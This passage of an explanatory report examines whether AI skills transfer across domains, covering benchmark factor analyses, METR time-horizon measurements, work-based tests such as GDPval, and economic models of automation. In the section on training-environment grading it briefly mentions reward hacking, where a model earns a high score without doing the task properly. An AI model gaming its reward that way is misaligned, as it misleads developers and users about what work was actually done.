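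A general factor can therefore arise in at least three ways. Skills may transfer, so that better training in one subject raises scores in the others. Some developers may train their models more thoroughly than others on every subject. Or a common cause, such as the amount of computing used in training (compute), may improve each skill separately.

Epoch AI's 2025 analysis describes two extreme possibilities. In a "deep" world, a single ability determines performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can only raise or lower that ability. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but customers want many abilities, so developers pay for them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. The Claudiness component is slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's focus on programming did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.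 Epoch AI considers developers' heavy spending on specialised training data stronger evidence, though that training might also transfer widely.

Studies of humans show that inferring transfer from a general factor is risky. People's test scores have a strong general factor, yet the training programmes that Sala and colleagues reviewed produced no far transfer on average. The general factor is based on correlations in scores across people, so it does not measure whether learning one task improves a person's performance on another.

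The absence of a factor also does not show that models lack a widely useful skill, because factor analysis can only detect differences between models. If every model in a sample had learned the same skill equally well, that skill would raise all their scores by similar amounts and would not appear as a factor.

### Data that could separate the explanations

Some comparisons would give different results depending on the cause:

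| Comparison | If skills transfer | If developers train each subject separately | If compute improves each trained skill separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave law out of training and add compute for other subjects | The law score rises | The law score stays low | The law score stays low |
| Compare models trained with equal compute | Scores can still correlate | Scores correlate if some developers train more thoroughly | The correlation largely disappears |
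| Give models an unusual test released after their training | General capability predicts the score | It predicts little, unless training included similar tasks | It predicts little, unless training included similar tasks |

The first comparison is the most informative because it involves changing the training directly. The cross-domain experiments made this comparison with small models, and transfer depended heavily on the pair of subjects.

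Existing data allow only a rough version of the second. Ruan and colleagues found that their components rose linearly with the logarithm of compute within each family of models, as would be expected from a common cause. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, general ability correlated at 0.54 with the number of parameters, which accounts for about 29% of the variation. That leaves much unexplained, but parameters are an incomplete measure of compute, which also depends on the amount of training data. Krakauer's adjustment for release date doesn't fully account for compute either, since two models released on the same day can differ greatly in compute.

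Hernandez and colleagues found that larger models benefited more from pretraining when they learned Python. If this holds more widely, extra compute raises scores partly by increasing transfer, and removing the effect of compute from the data would also remove some of the effect of transfer.

Epoch AI proposes a version of the third comparison, which is to find an uncontaminated benchmark that measures something unusual and check whether scores on it correlate with general capability. But without a list of the training data, outsiders can't tell what is unusual for a model. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, which could bias the choice of tests. New benchmarks arrive regularly. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced in July that seven recently added benchmarks would feed into the index. Researchers could estimate a new benchmark's difficulty from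 a few models' scores and then predict the other models' scores. Accurate predictions would be evidence of transfer only if developers had not trained the models on similar tasks.

Epoch AI also found that, across 17 benchmarks, the median correlation was 0.79 between two benchmarks in the same subject category and 0.68 between two in different categories. The small difference shows that models' rankings are similar across subjects, but training on every subject at once could produce the same result even if skills didn't transfer easily between them.

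### Measuring how general one system is

A general factor describes a group of models, so it cannot show how general any one of them is. It can also change when the group changes. Adding many copies of one unusual, specialized model, which is easy to do with software, could alter the factor without changing any of the original models.

In 2021, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed two measures that apply to a single system. Both start from a curve, ψ(h), that gives the system's success rate at each level of difficulty h. Capability, Ψ, is the area under the curve. Generality depends on whether the system succeeds consistently up to some level of difficulty, or solves some hard problems while failing easy ones. They calculate it from the spread, S:

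S = √(Ψ × (2H − Ψ)), generality = 1 / S

H is the average difficulty of the problems the system solves, counting each difficulty level equally. A system that solves everything up to a certain level and nothing beyond it has no spread and infinite generality. A normalised version runs from −1 to +1. Here are three systems tested on problems with difficulties spread evenly from 0 to 10:

| What the system solves | Capability | H | Spread | Normalised generality |
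|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything up to difficulty 5, nothing harder | 5 | 2.5 | 0 | +1 |
| Half the problems at every level | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Nothing up to difficulty 5, everything harder | 5 | 7.5 | 7.1 | −1 |

All three solve half the problems, so they have the same average score. The second could be a system that solves every accounting problem and no legal ones. The measure detects this kind of specialisation without anyone first dividing the problems into subjects.

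Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied a measure of generality to puzzles that involve continuing a series of letters. Two simple programs that looked for arithmetic patterns had high capability but were less general than most of the people tested. They could solve some difficult series that followed their pattern, but failed on easy series that followed another. In a separate test of 496 people solving mazes, no single factor accounted for more than 12.3% of the variation in scores, yet some individuals were very general. A group can therefore have a weak general factor even when some of its members are highly general.

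The result depends on how researchers measure difficulty. Problems that are easy for people may be hard for models, so a model could look specialised on a human scale of difficulty but general on another. The measure also ignores how a system acquired its skills, so the hypothetical product with 5,000 separate models could score +1. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suggest extending the method to learning, with each task's difficulty depending partly on how much instruction the system receives. A system would then count as general if it could learn a wide range of new tasks with the same limited help, and the method would be much closer to measuring transfer.

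## Records of AI at work

Benchmark scores matter to an employer only if the ability behind them transfers to jobs. Developers train models largely on well-defined tasks whose answers a program can check. Much paid work is less clearly defined, and someone has to judge whether the result is good enough. Records of AI at work show how far performance drops between the two settings, but rarely why, because they include no comparison model.

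### How METR measures time horizons

The best-known measure of how much work a model can do unaided comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, used skilled people to estimate how long each of 170 software and research tasks takes. They then gave the tasks to 12 models released since 2019 and fitted a curve to each model's successes and failures:

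P(success) = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), and β controls how sharply success falls each time the task doubles in length. σ is the same function as in the Epoch Capabilities Index. If a model has a horizon of four hours and β is 0.6, the curve predicts success on 77% of one-hour tasks and 23% of sixteen-hour tasks. Its predicted success rate reaches 80% only on tasks of about 48 minutes or less, so a headline time horizon depends heavily on the success rate used to define it.

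The horizon is measured in the time people need for a task, so it depends on which people were timed. The model itself may finish much faster. METR's testers knew the field but had never seen the particular task. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* cites an estimate that an expert who already knows the project might need only a tenth of the time. A ten-hour horizon could then correspond to one hour of that expert's work.

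METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the idea to other organisations' benchmarks, usually working from overall success rates. On METR's own tasks, this shortcut gave results within a factor of two of the full method. Horizons in software, competition mathematics and science questions clustered between about 50 and 200 minutes in mid-2025. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but were growing at a similar rate. Similar growth rates, like correlated benchmark scores, don't prove transfer, and a model's horizon in software was a poor guide to its horizon in operating a computer this way.

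### The 2026 measurements and their limits

In January 2026, *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports the later figure for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Model | Horizon at 50% success | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
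| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

The last interval is so wide because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had few tasks hard enough to show the upper limit of its ability. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. The choice of tasks also affects the results. When METR changed the set, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 also fell, from 165 days to 131.

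Errors in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short. METR (2026), in a note on its modelling assumptions, suggested that correcting for noise in those times might cut the leading models' horizons by about 30%, but could not rule out no change or a cut of as much as 60%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that counting people's failed attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis, so the rate of growth is better established than the horizon of any one model. The doubling time could also change if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, but this possible bias remains untested.

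### Untidy tasks

Many of METR's tasks lack features that make ordinary work difficult. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin lists several that Kwa and colleagues had acknowledged. A program scores every task, which leaves less room for judgement. No task involves other people or AI agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few penalize mistakes. Witkin concludes that one can learn almost nothing from the results about whether AI will replace workers. Kwa and colleagues also rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. This is some evidence against Witkin's conclusion, though even the messiest of these tasks were tidy compared with office work.

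METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared automatic scoring with manual review. Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked on real requests for changes to open-source software, and its code passed the maintainers' own tests 38% of the time. METR then reviewed a sample of the work and found none that a maintainer could have accepted as it stood. Code that worked could still lack documentation or adequate tests of its own. The sample was small and the model is old, but the result shows that automatic scoring can differ from an employer's judgment.

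A real project can also be hard because people have already made the easy improvements. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a July 2026 experiment with the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 of labour for each 1% gain in speed. Six models started from a heavily optimised version, with a budget of up to $10,000 per attempt. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5%, while the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. Anyone can check a training time, so a lack of clear feedback does not explain these modest results.

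*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's time-horizon measurements in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The update also included tasks that depend on judgement. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only two kinds of task, and METR's staff know unusually well what they want from an evaluation. Even so, a model that can do a week of programming is evidently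 not as good at deciding what is worth building.

### Tests made from paid work

Two tests from late 2025 used tasks that people had done for pay. OpenAI built GDPval around well-paid occupations in nine large sectors of the American economy, choosing occupations whose work is mostly digital. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index from freelance projects, leaving out those that required conversation with the client.

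| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320, written by professionals in 44 occupations and based on their own work | 240 projects, each with the original brief, files and finished work |
| Average time for a person | About 7 hours | About 29 hours |
| How judges decided | Professionals compared the model's work with an expert's, without knowing which was which | Evaluators asked whether a reasonable client would accept the work |
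| Best early result | 47.6% as good as the expert's or better (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% acceptable (Manus, an AI agent) |

OpenAI later reported much higher GDPval scores for its own models: 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. The 2.5% result on the Remote Labor Index predates every model released in 2026, so it doesn't show what current systems can do. It is still useful for comparison with GDPval's first results, which came out within weeks of it.

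Length alone could account for much of the difference. Suppose a 29-hour project consists of four parts, each about as long as a GDPval task. If a model does each part acceptably 47.6% of the time, and a client rejects the project when any part fails, the model will succeed on about 5% of projects. The two results therefore need not conflict, although the real projects don't divide so neatly and failures in different parts often occur together.

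The kinds of work differed too. GDPval tasks mostly involve producing documents, spreadsheets and slides, which are close to what language models produce in training. The freelance projects included animation, architectural drawings, video games and audio, which require a model to operate specialised software and notice when the result looks or sounds wrong. The standards of success also differed. GDPval's headline score doesn't distinguish a narrow loss from a severe one, so a model can match experts in half of all comparisons while producing unusable work in many of the others.

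GDPval also gives the model a clear request and the relevant files. The professional who wrote the task has already decided what needs doing, which is part of the job. This help corresponds to the hint that Gick and Holyoak gave their students. A high score therefore shows that a model can carry out specified professional work. GDPval does not test whether a model can work out what needs doing, as an accountant does when she finds out for herself why a client's figures look odd.

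### What AI companies record about their own work

AI companies use their own models heavily and can see the results. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under the direction of people, who still set the priorities. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The Rundown AI points out that OpenAI's success charts left out tasks with uncertain outcomes.

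A November follow-up, also called *Research acceleration*, estimates how often agents succeeded without help. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of assignments to monitor a training run, 35% of those to launch one, and 25% of those to write code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports success rates for broader categories, with 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. The low rate for writing code for the systems that run finished models shows that ability is uneven even within programming, the field where models have had the most training.

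The agents' success rates depend partly on which tasks researchers choose to give them. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may reflect changes in what its researchers delegate. Researchers may learn to hand over only what agents do well, which raises the success rate, or they may trust better agents with harder work, which lowers it.

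Naam compares these records with benchmark results and concludes that the benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and nine minutes long at Google. The Google figure comes from a chart covering a single period, which Google DeepMind published with its Gemini 4 Argon model. He raised the OpenAI figure above what the company's data imply to allow for ambiguous or impossible assignments and faulty tools. Estimates from benchmarks, which forecasters also use to predict AGI, were 33 times longer than his OpenAI figure and 41 times longer than his Google figure.

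OpenAI's published rates allow a rough check. If typical tasks in the two groups take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, a METR-style curve through the rates of 46% and 35% reaches 50% at about 2.2 hours and 80% at about 16 minutes. The 80% figure lies far outside the range of the two data points, so its agreement with Naam's may be partly luck. The 50% figure is more reliable, and is about one-eighteenth of the 40 hours reported for Astra on METR's tasks.

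Much of that gap may come from how each organisation counts human time. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the project, while METR's people were newcomers, the same work could appear up to ten times longer on METR's scale. That would leave a gap of about a factor of two at 50% success. The gap at 80% is too large for this explanation alone. On METR's tests, Claude Mythos Preview reached 80% success at four hours and 50% at roughly 16, so the task length at 50% was about four times the length at 80%. On the curve through OpenAI's rates, it is eight times. Length therefore seems to predict failure less well at work, where a short assignment can go wrong for reasons that have little to do with its length.

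In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the figure depends on how Claude distinguishes leading a piece of work from helping with it. Because the figure is a share of work, not a success rate, it can't be compared with OpenAI's 46%.

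METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. Its report, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, found that benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research. Staff said that AI helped mainly by assisting people, and less through fully autonomous work. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found convincing, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement. METR also measured progress by benchmark scores, so the study can't show whether models improved equally on tasks that are hard to score.

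### Why software is ahead of other occupations

When Anthropic sorted conversations with Claude by occupation in early 2025, about 37% concerned computing and mathematics, which employ about 3% of American workers. Claude is popular with programmers, so the figure exaggerates the difference, but others see the same pattern. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy estimates that around 20 million people use the most advanced models professionally in programming and mathematics, according to Business Today. He thinks most professionals still see only a modest benefit.

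Weak transfer could explain why software leads in AI uptake, since developers have trained their models most heavily on code and mathematics. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in capabilities is concentrated in those two fields. But software has other advantages. Much of the context a programmer needs is already written down in the code repository. Automatic tests catch many mistakes before they do harm. The people who build AI tools are themselves programmers and adopt them readily. Software would therefore also lead if the main obstacle in other fields were missing context, unreliable output or slow adoption, and uneven uptake can't show which of these explanations matters most.

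Slow adoption is hardly the obstacle at OpenAI, where the median researcher's daily use of agents in October was worth $2,400 at list prices. Infobae reports that two-thirds of researchers ran four or more agents at once at peak times. Yet agents failed on more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks. Researchers find them valuable anyway because they can recognise bad output and try again. A firm whose staff would need hours to check each result would gain much less from agents with the same success rate.

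AI agents performed unreliably on ShellBench, a test of everyday tasks published in November 2026. Its designers based it on more than ten million real interactions with AI agents and ran every task three times under identical conditions. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* reports that GPT-6 Astra, the best model, succeeded in all three runs on fewer than half of the tasks. In one task, agents failed to account for a school pickup 79.5% of the time. The test environment included emails and calendars, so if the pickup was recorded there, the agents had the information and did not apply it, much like the students who remembered the story of the general but didn't use it on the tumour problem.

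Outside the AI companies, adoption probably lags behind ability. Scores on GDPval rose from 47.6% to 83% in about six months, faster than most organisations can reassign work and responsibility for mistakes. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argues that a new record for autonomous work won't by itself persuade firms to hand over control. Firms are cautious partly because of real failures, so it is hard to separate slow adoption from unreliable output.

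Firms could collect better evidence. To test for missing context, an employer could give an agent and a qualified newcomer the same documents for the same assignments. If the newcomer succeeds and the agent does not, the documents contained enough context. Repeating each assignment would distinguish an agent that sometimes succeeds, which has a reliability problem, from one that never does. Managers could also judge finished work without knowing who produced it. If they accept the agent's work and the firm still doesn't use the agent, the obstacle is organisational.

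Testing for transfer would also require a comparison model, which only the developer can train. Employers could then give both models the same assignments, with the same documents, tools and supervision.

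## Economic models of automation with strong and weak transfer

If little of what a model learns from one kind of work transfers to others, developers have to train a model for each kind separately. Whether that expense would stop automation depends on how many kinds of work there are, how much training for each one costs, and whether developers can prepare for them in advance.

### The cost of automating one domain after another

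A simple, purely illustrative model shows how these quantities interact. Suppose developers want to automate n domains, such as tax accounting or insurance claims. The first costs c, and each later one costs (1 − t)c, where t is the share of the work that transfer saves:

total cost = c × [1 + (n − 1)(1 − t)]

With 200 domains and $50 million for the first, the totals are:

| Share saved by transfer (t) | Each later domain | Total |
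|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50 million | $10 billion |
| 0.5 | $25 million | about $5 billion |
| 0.9 | $5 million | about $1 billion |

The $50 million is an assumption, but market prices make it plausible. For an Epoch AI newsletter, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at companies that build or use RL environments. An RL environment is a simulated workplace, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program, in which a model attempts tasks and a grader scores the results. Most tasks cost $200 to $2,000, and a copy of a website or program costs about $20,000 to $300,000. At the top of both ranges, 20,000 tasks and 30 copied programs would cost $49 million.

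The computing needed for training would roughly double that figure. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, projected that a model would soon make 64 attempts at each task and produce 500,000 tokens (word fragments) per attempt. At $15 per million tokens, that comes to $480. If developers use each task in five training runs, the cost is $2,400 per task, or $48 million for 20,000 tasks. The 20,000 is the least certain number, because nobody has shown how many tasks it takes to automate a profession.

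Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend around $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026. Even with no transfer, preparing tasks for 200 domains would cost about half that, and training on them would bring the total to about $19 billion. The potential return is much larger. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Announcing Mechanize Inc*, put total American wages at around $18 trillion a year, an average of $90 billion for each of 200 domains. Weak transfer alone therefore need not stop automation when there are few domains and developers can train for them in advance.

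Using a single value of t is a simplification. In the cross-domain experiments, practising logic helped a model with mathematics far more than practising mathematics helped it with logic, so the real cost would depend on the order of training. Other economic models do not count domains. *GATE* (2025), from Epoch AI, ties automation to growth in computing power and better algorithms, while *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) ties it to data. Tying automation to computing power comes close to assuming strong transfer, because there is no separate cost for bringing the system into each domain.

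### When every workplace is a separate domain

Much of what an accountant needs to know applies to only one employer, such as which clients pay late, who must approve a large purchase, and why one account has a misleading name. If each workplace counts as a domain, n runs into the millions. With five million workplaces, and again $50 million for the first, the model gives these costs:

| Share saved by transfer (t) | Each later workplace | Total |
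|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $5 million | $25 trillion |
| 0.99 | $500,000 | $2.5 trillion |
| 0.999 | $50,000 | $250 billion |
| 0.9999 | $5,000 | $25 billion |

At t = 0.99, bringing the system into one more workplace costs $500,000, as much as employing someone at $50,000 a year for a decade. If a new bookkeeper needs $1,000 worth of colleagues' time to learn the job, the system would need t = 0.99998 to match that cost.

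Such high values are more plausible than they seem, because workplaces in the same occupation share most of what there is to learn. A more realistic model would have two levels, occupations and workplaces. Training for 200 occupations would cost $10 billion with no transfer between occupations, and adapting the result to five million workplaces at $5,000 each would cost another $25 billion. Most of the money would go to adaptation, even though adapting to one workplace would cost only a ten-thousandth as much as training for one occupation.

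Even with enough money, developers can't buy knowledge that exists only on the job. A firm can put its written policies in the model's prompt, but the model has to learn the firm's unwritten habits by working there. If it doesn't retain what it learns, the firm has to teach it again. When n is this large, how much work can be automated depends on both transfer and continual learning.

Will Brown and Johannes Hagemann of Prime Intellect, which runs a platform for sharing RL environments, expect companies to do much of this adaptation themselves. Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments* summarises their view that the most successful AI products will use models trained further on specific workflows, and that every company will become an AI research lab. Their prediction makes sense if general models don't transfer well enough to each company's work. Companies training their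 own models would also create demand for Prime Intellect's platform.

### Which domains can developers train for?

*ARC-AGI-3* gives two conditions under which current reasoning models can automate a domain. The underlying model must know enough about the domain, and the domain must provide exact feedback on whether an answer is correct. Much of programming meets both conditions. Work that depends on a firm's unwritten habits does not meet the first, and judging whether the firm's accounts give a fair picture does not meet the second.

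The ARC Prize Foundation concludes that a model's reasoning ability remains tied to the subjects it has trained on, which amounts to weak transfer. It expects companies to invest first in automating domains where they can assemble the data, computing power and labour, and where they expect a profit. Many other uses are still too expensive, although more will become practical as models become more efficient.

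The Foundation contrasts this with human reasoning, which it says is not bound by domain knowledge. That claim is too strong, since a bookkeeper also needs to learn accounting, and most of Gick and Holyoak's students failed to apply an idea from one field to another without a hint. The second condition may also be stricter than necessary. Barber and Denain describe using language models as graders that apply a written list of criteria, so training can proceed with inexact feedback. The risk is reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task properly. Their interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment.

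In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Daron Acemoglu similarly distinguishes easy-to-learn tasks, where actions have clear results and success is measurable, from hard-to-learn tasks, which depend heavily on context and have no objective measure of success. He argues that early studies of AI mostly measured gains on easy tasks, and that gains on hard ones will be smaller. This amounts to assuming that success on easy tasks transfers only partly to hard ones.

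He expects AI to add little to productivity growth overall, less than 0.1 percentage points a year over a decade, according to Jones and Tonetti (2026) in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. Aghion and Bunel questioned some of his data choices and estimated 0.7 points a year. Over ten years, productivity would rise by about 1% under his estimate and about 7% under theirs.

### Building training environments for the whole economy

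Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil founded the startup Mechanize in 2025 to automate all work. They plan to build environments that simulate the full scope of people's jobs, including long tasks without clear criteria for success, coordination with colleagues, and interruptions. For now, Mechanize concentrates on software engineering and sells its environments to AI companies.

*The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) accepts that transfer from RL is currently weak, but predicts that training in thousands of diverse environments will produce models that adapt quickly to new tasks. It compares RL today with language modelling before GPT-3, when developers got the best results by fine-tuning a model for each task. GPT-3 learned from a much larger body of text and could take on many tasks after seeing a few examples.

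In the cost model, this would mean that t starts low and rises as developers add domains. If the first 50 of 200 domains cost $50 million each and t then reaches 0.9, the total is $3.25 billion instead of $10 billion. Early domains would be worth training for even at a loss, because they would make later ones cheaper.

The amount of training required would be very large. DeepSeek-R1's RL stage used about 600,000 mathematics problems, which would take a person about six years of continuous work at five minutes each. Barnett and colleagues estimate that using as much computing for RL as for pretraining would require around 10,000 years' worth of tasks. That is about 11 million tasks if each takes a person eight hours. At the prices Barber and Denain report, creating them would cost between $2 billion and $22 billion.

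Barnett and colleagues propose "replication training" to produce many of these tasks. A model receives a detailed specification of an existing program and has to write one that behaves identically. Comparing the two programs gives exact feedback, and the supply of existing software is large. However, the method works only for software, and they doubt that it would automate all labour, since a model that writes excellent code might still be poor at management or at planning in other fields.

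They also expect models trained in richer environments to learn from their own successes and failures at work. *How to fully automate software engineering* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) describes the current failure to generalise as a problem of data, not algorithms. If that is right, the same investment would help with both the 200 occupations and the five million workplaces. Otherwise, environments could cover every occupation and still leave the system unable to pick up a firm's unwritten habits.

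The experiments on small models offer only partial support. Cheng and colleagues found that mixed training worked well, but Hu and colleagues found no transfer from finance to medicine or law. Neither study used anything close to thousands of environments. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to create but don't transfer as well to other abilities, so the choice of environments may matter as much as their number.

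Grading is another difficulty. A program can check whether code passes its tests, but it is much harder to check whether the code will be easy to maintain or suit a customer who was unsure what to ask for. Erdil and colleagues therefore think software engineering could be among the first office jobs that AI partly automates and among the last it automates completely.

Quality control may also slow the plan. Barber and Denain's interviewees said finding experts to write tasks was easier than managing them and checking their work, and one complained that many copied websites are too buggy to be useful. Extra money would not immediately solve this, so the cost of each domain could stay high even as the number of environments grows.

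### Why the remaining tasks limit growth

The cost model doesn't include the value of automating each domain. Jones and Tonetti, economists at Stanford, argue that the last tasks to be automated may matter most. A restaurant with an infinitely fast kitchen can't serve more meals than its waiters can carry. Jones and Tonetti call tasks that hold back the rest in this way "weak links."

The strength of the effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, unlimited output of some tasks still leaves total output finite. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of the economy's costs, output is multiplied by:

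(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Jones and Tonetti use σ = 0.3 as their main value and treat cognitive work as one-third of the economy. Their formula gives these increases in output:

| Tasks automated | Share of costs | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| All cognitive work | 33% | 19% | 50% | 238% |

Perfect automation of software would therefore add very little to the economy, even though software is the field where AI is most advanced. The result for cognitive work depends heavily on σ. The formula holds the output of the remaining tasks fixed, so it leaves out any gain from displaced workers moving into those tasks.

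If 5% of tasks could never be automated, infinite productivity in the other 95% would multiply output by about 3.6 at σ = 0.3. Growth would eventually slow to the rate at which people improve at the remaining work, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5% a year. Their examples of such work include running a kindergarten class and calming a patient with dementia at night.

They also simulate growth under two assumptions about how fast machines improve:

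- **As in American business since 1950:** Machines' productivity grows 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. Economic growth reaches only about 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been at a constant growth rate.
- **As in the computer industry:** The gap is 9.5 points a year. Economic growth approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes in the model become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always require people.

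These numbers are uncertain. Jones and Tonetti estimated past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks had been automated in each period, a step they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation were half their estimate, their lower limit for the historical gap of 3.6 points would fall to 0.1. They also label the paper preliminary.

Their historical analysis nevertheless shows why using machines for more kinds of work could matter more than making them better at any one task. They estimate that if businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would have been lost, even with machines improving as fast as they did.

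The simulations have no explicit measure of transfer, but they generously assume that it is strong. A single stock of ideas raises machines' productivity by the same percentage on every task they can do at all, so progress in programming helps machines in nursing or construction as much as in programming. With weak transfer, improvements would arrive mainly where companies had paid for them, and the neglected tasks would hold back growth for longer.

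Strong transfer could remove many weak links in quick succession. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with the 13% it attributes to Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario. Its prediction is higher because its author expects automation to happen sooner. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces most of this disagreement to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks.

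Weak links may delay the benefits of AI but not the harm. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that faster growth requires automating the vast majority of weak links, but that damage to a single link can be very costly. A system superhuman only at software could still help someone hack the financial system.

### Uneven capability

Even within a domain that a company has paid to automate, a system may handle one task well and fail at a similar one. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, represents tasks as points along a line. The model knows the right answers at scattered points and estimates the answers in between. Its expected squared error for a task at distance a from the nearest known point on one side and b from the nearest on the other is:

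error = (a × b) / (a + b)

In a gap 8 units long, the error is 2 in the middle and close to 0 at the ends. In a gap 2 units long, it never exceeds 0.5.

Gans compares the known points to pylons that hold up a bridge with alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres. The simple average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average weighted by distance is 6.8 metres. A person who can tolerate an average of 6 metres would therefore be right to refuse to cross. Similarly, a benchmark that gives every span equal weight overstates how reliable users will find a system. If the known points are scattered at random, users face twice the average error that such a benchmark measures.

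Adding knowledge at random makes the system better but leaves it just as uneven. With twice as many pylons, the spans shrink to 1 and 4 metres, but the longer ones still make up 80% of the distance users cross. Developers could instead fill the largest gaps first. With the same number of known points, even spacing would halve the average error compared with random spacing. Developers could also have the system indicate when it is likely to be wrong. Users could then rely on it where it is likely to be right and use another method elsewhere, so a system too unreliable for general use can still be worth having.

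Gans's model allows only near transfer. Each known point on the line helps with nearby tasks but does not reduce the error in distant gaps. A system that had learned a general law, as Newton did for gravity, could be accurate across a wide gap with few known points. The model is theoretical, and Gans chose its assumptions partly to keep the mathematics manageable, so it shows how unevenness could slow adoption but not by how much.

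Unevenness also affects whether a firm can replace a team of people. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models an economy in which people have different weaknesses, while copies of an AI system largely share the same ones. Suppose a job has ten essential parts and the system can do nine. More copies of the system still can't do the tenth. Two bookkeepers who can each do only seven parts may cover all ten between them and finish the job. In this model, better transfer would be most valuable if it filled the gap that every copy shares.

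In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect slow adoption for reasons that don't depend on weak transfer. They argue that the speed at which people and organisations can change will limit AI's economic effects. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electricity because their owners had to redesign buildings and reorganise work around it. On this view, even a system that needed no training for a new workplace would spread slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. A hospital would still have to test it, change its procedures and decide who is responsible for its errors.

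## Arguments and forecasts about AGI timelines

AGI could arrive much sooner if transfer is strong, or if systems learn to pick up new work by themselves. Outsiders can't measure transfer in the leading models, so forecasts of AGI rest largely on the judgement of experts, some of whom train large models.

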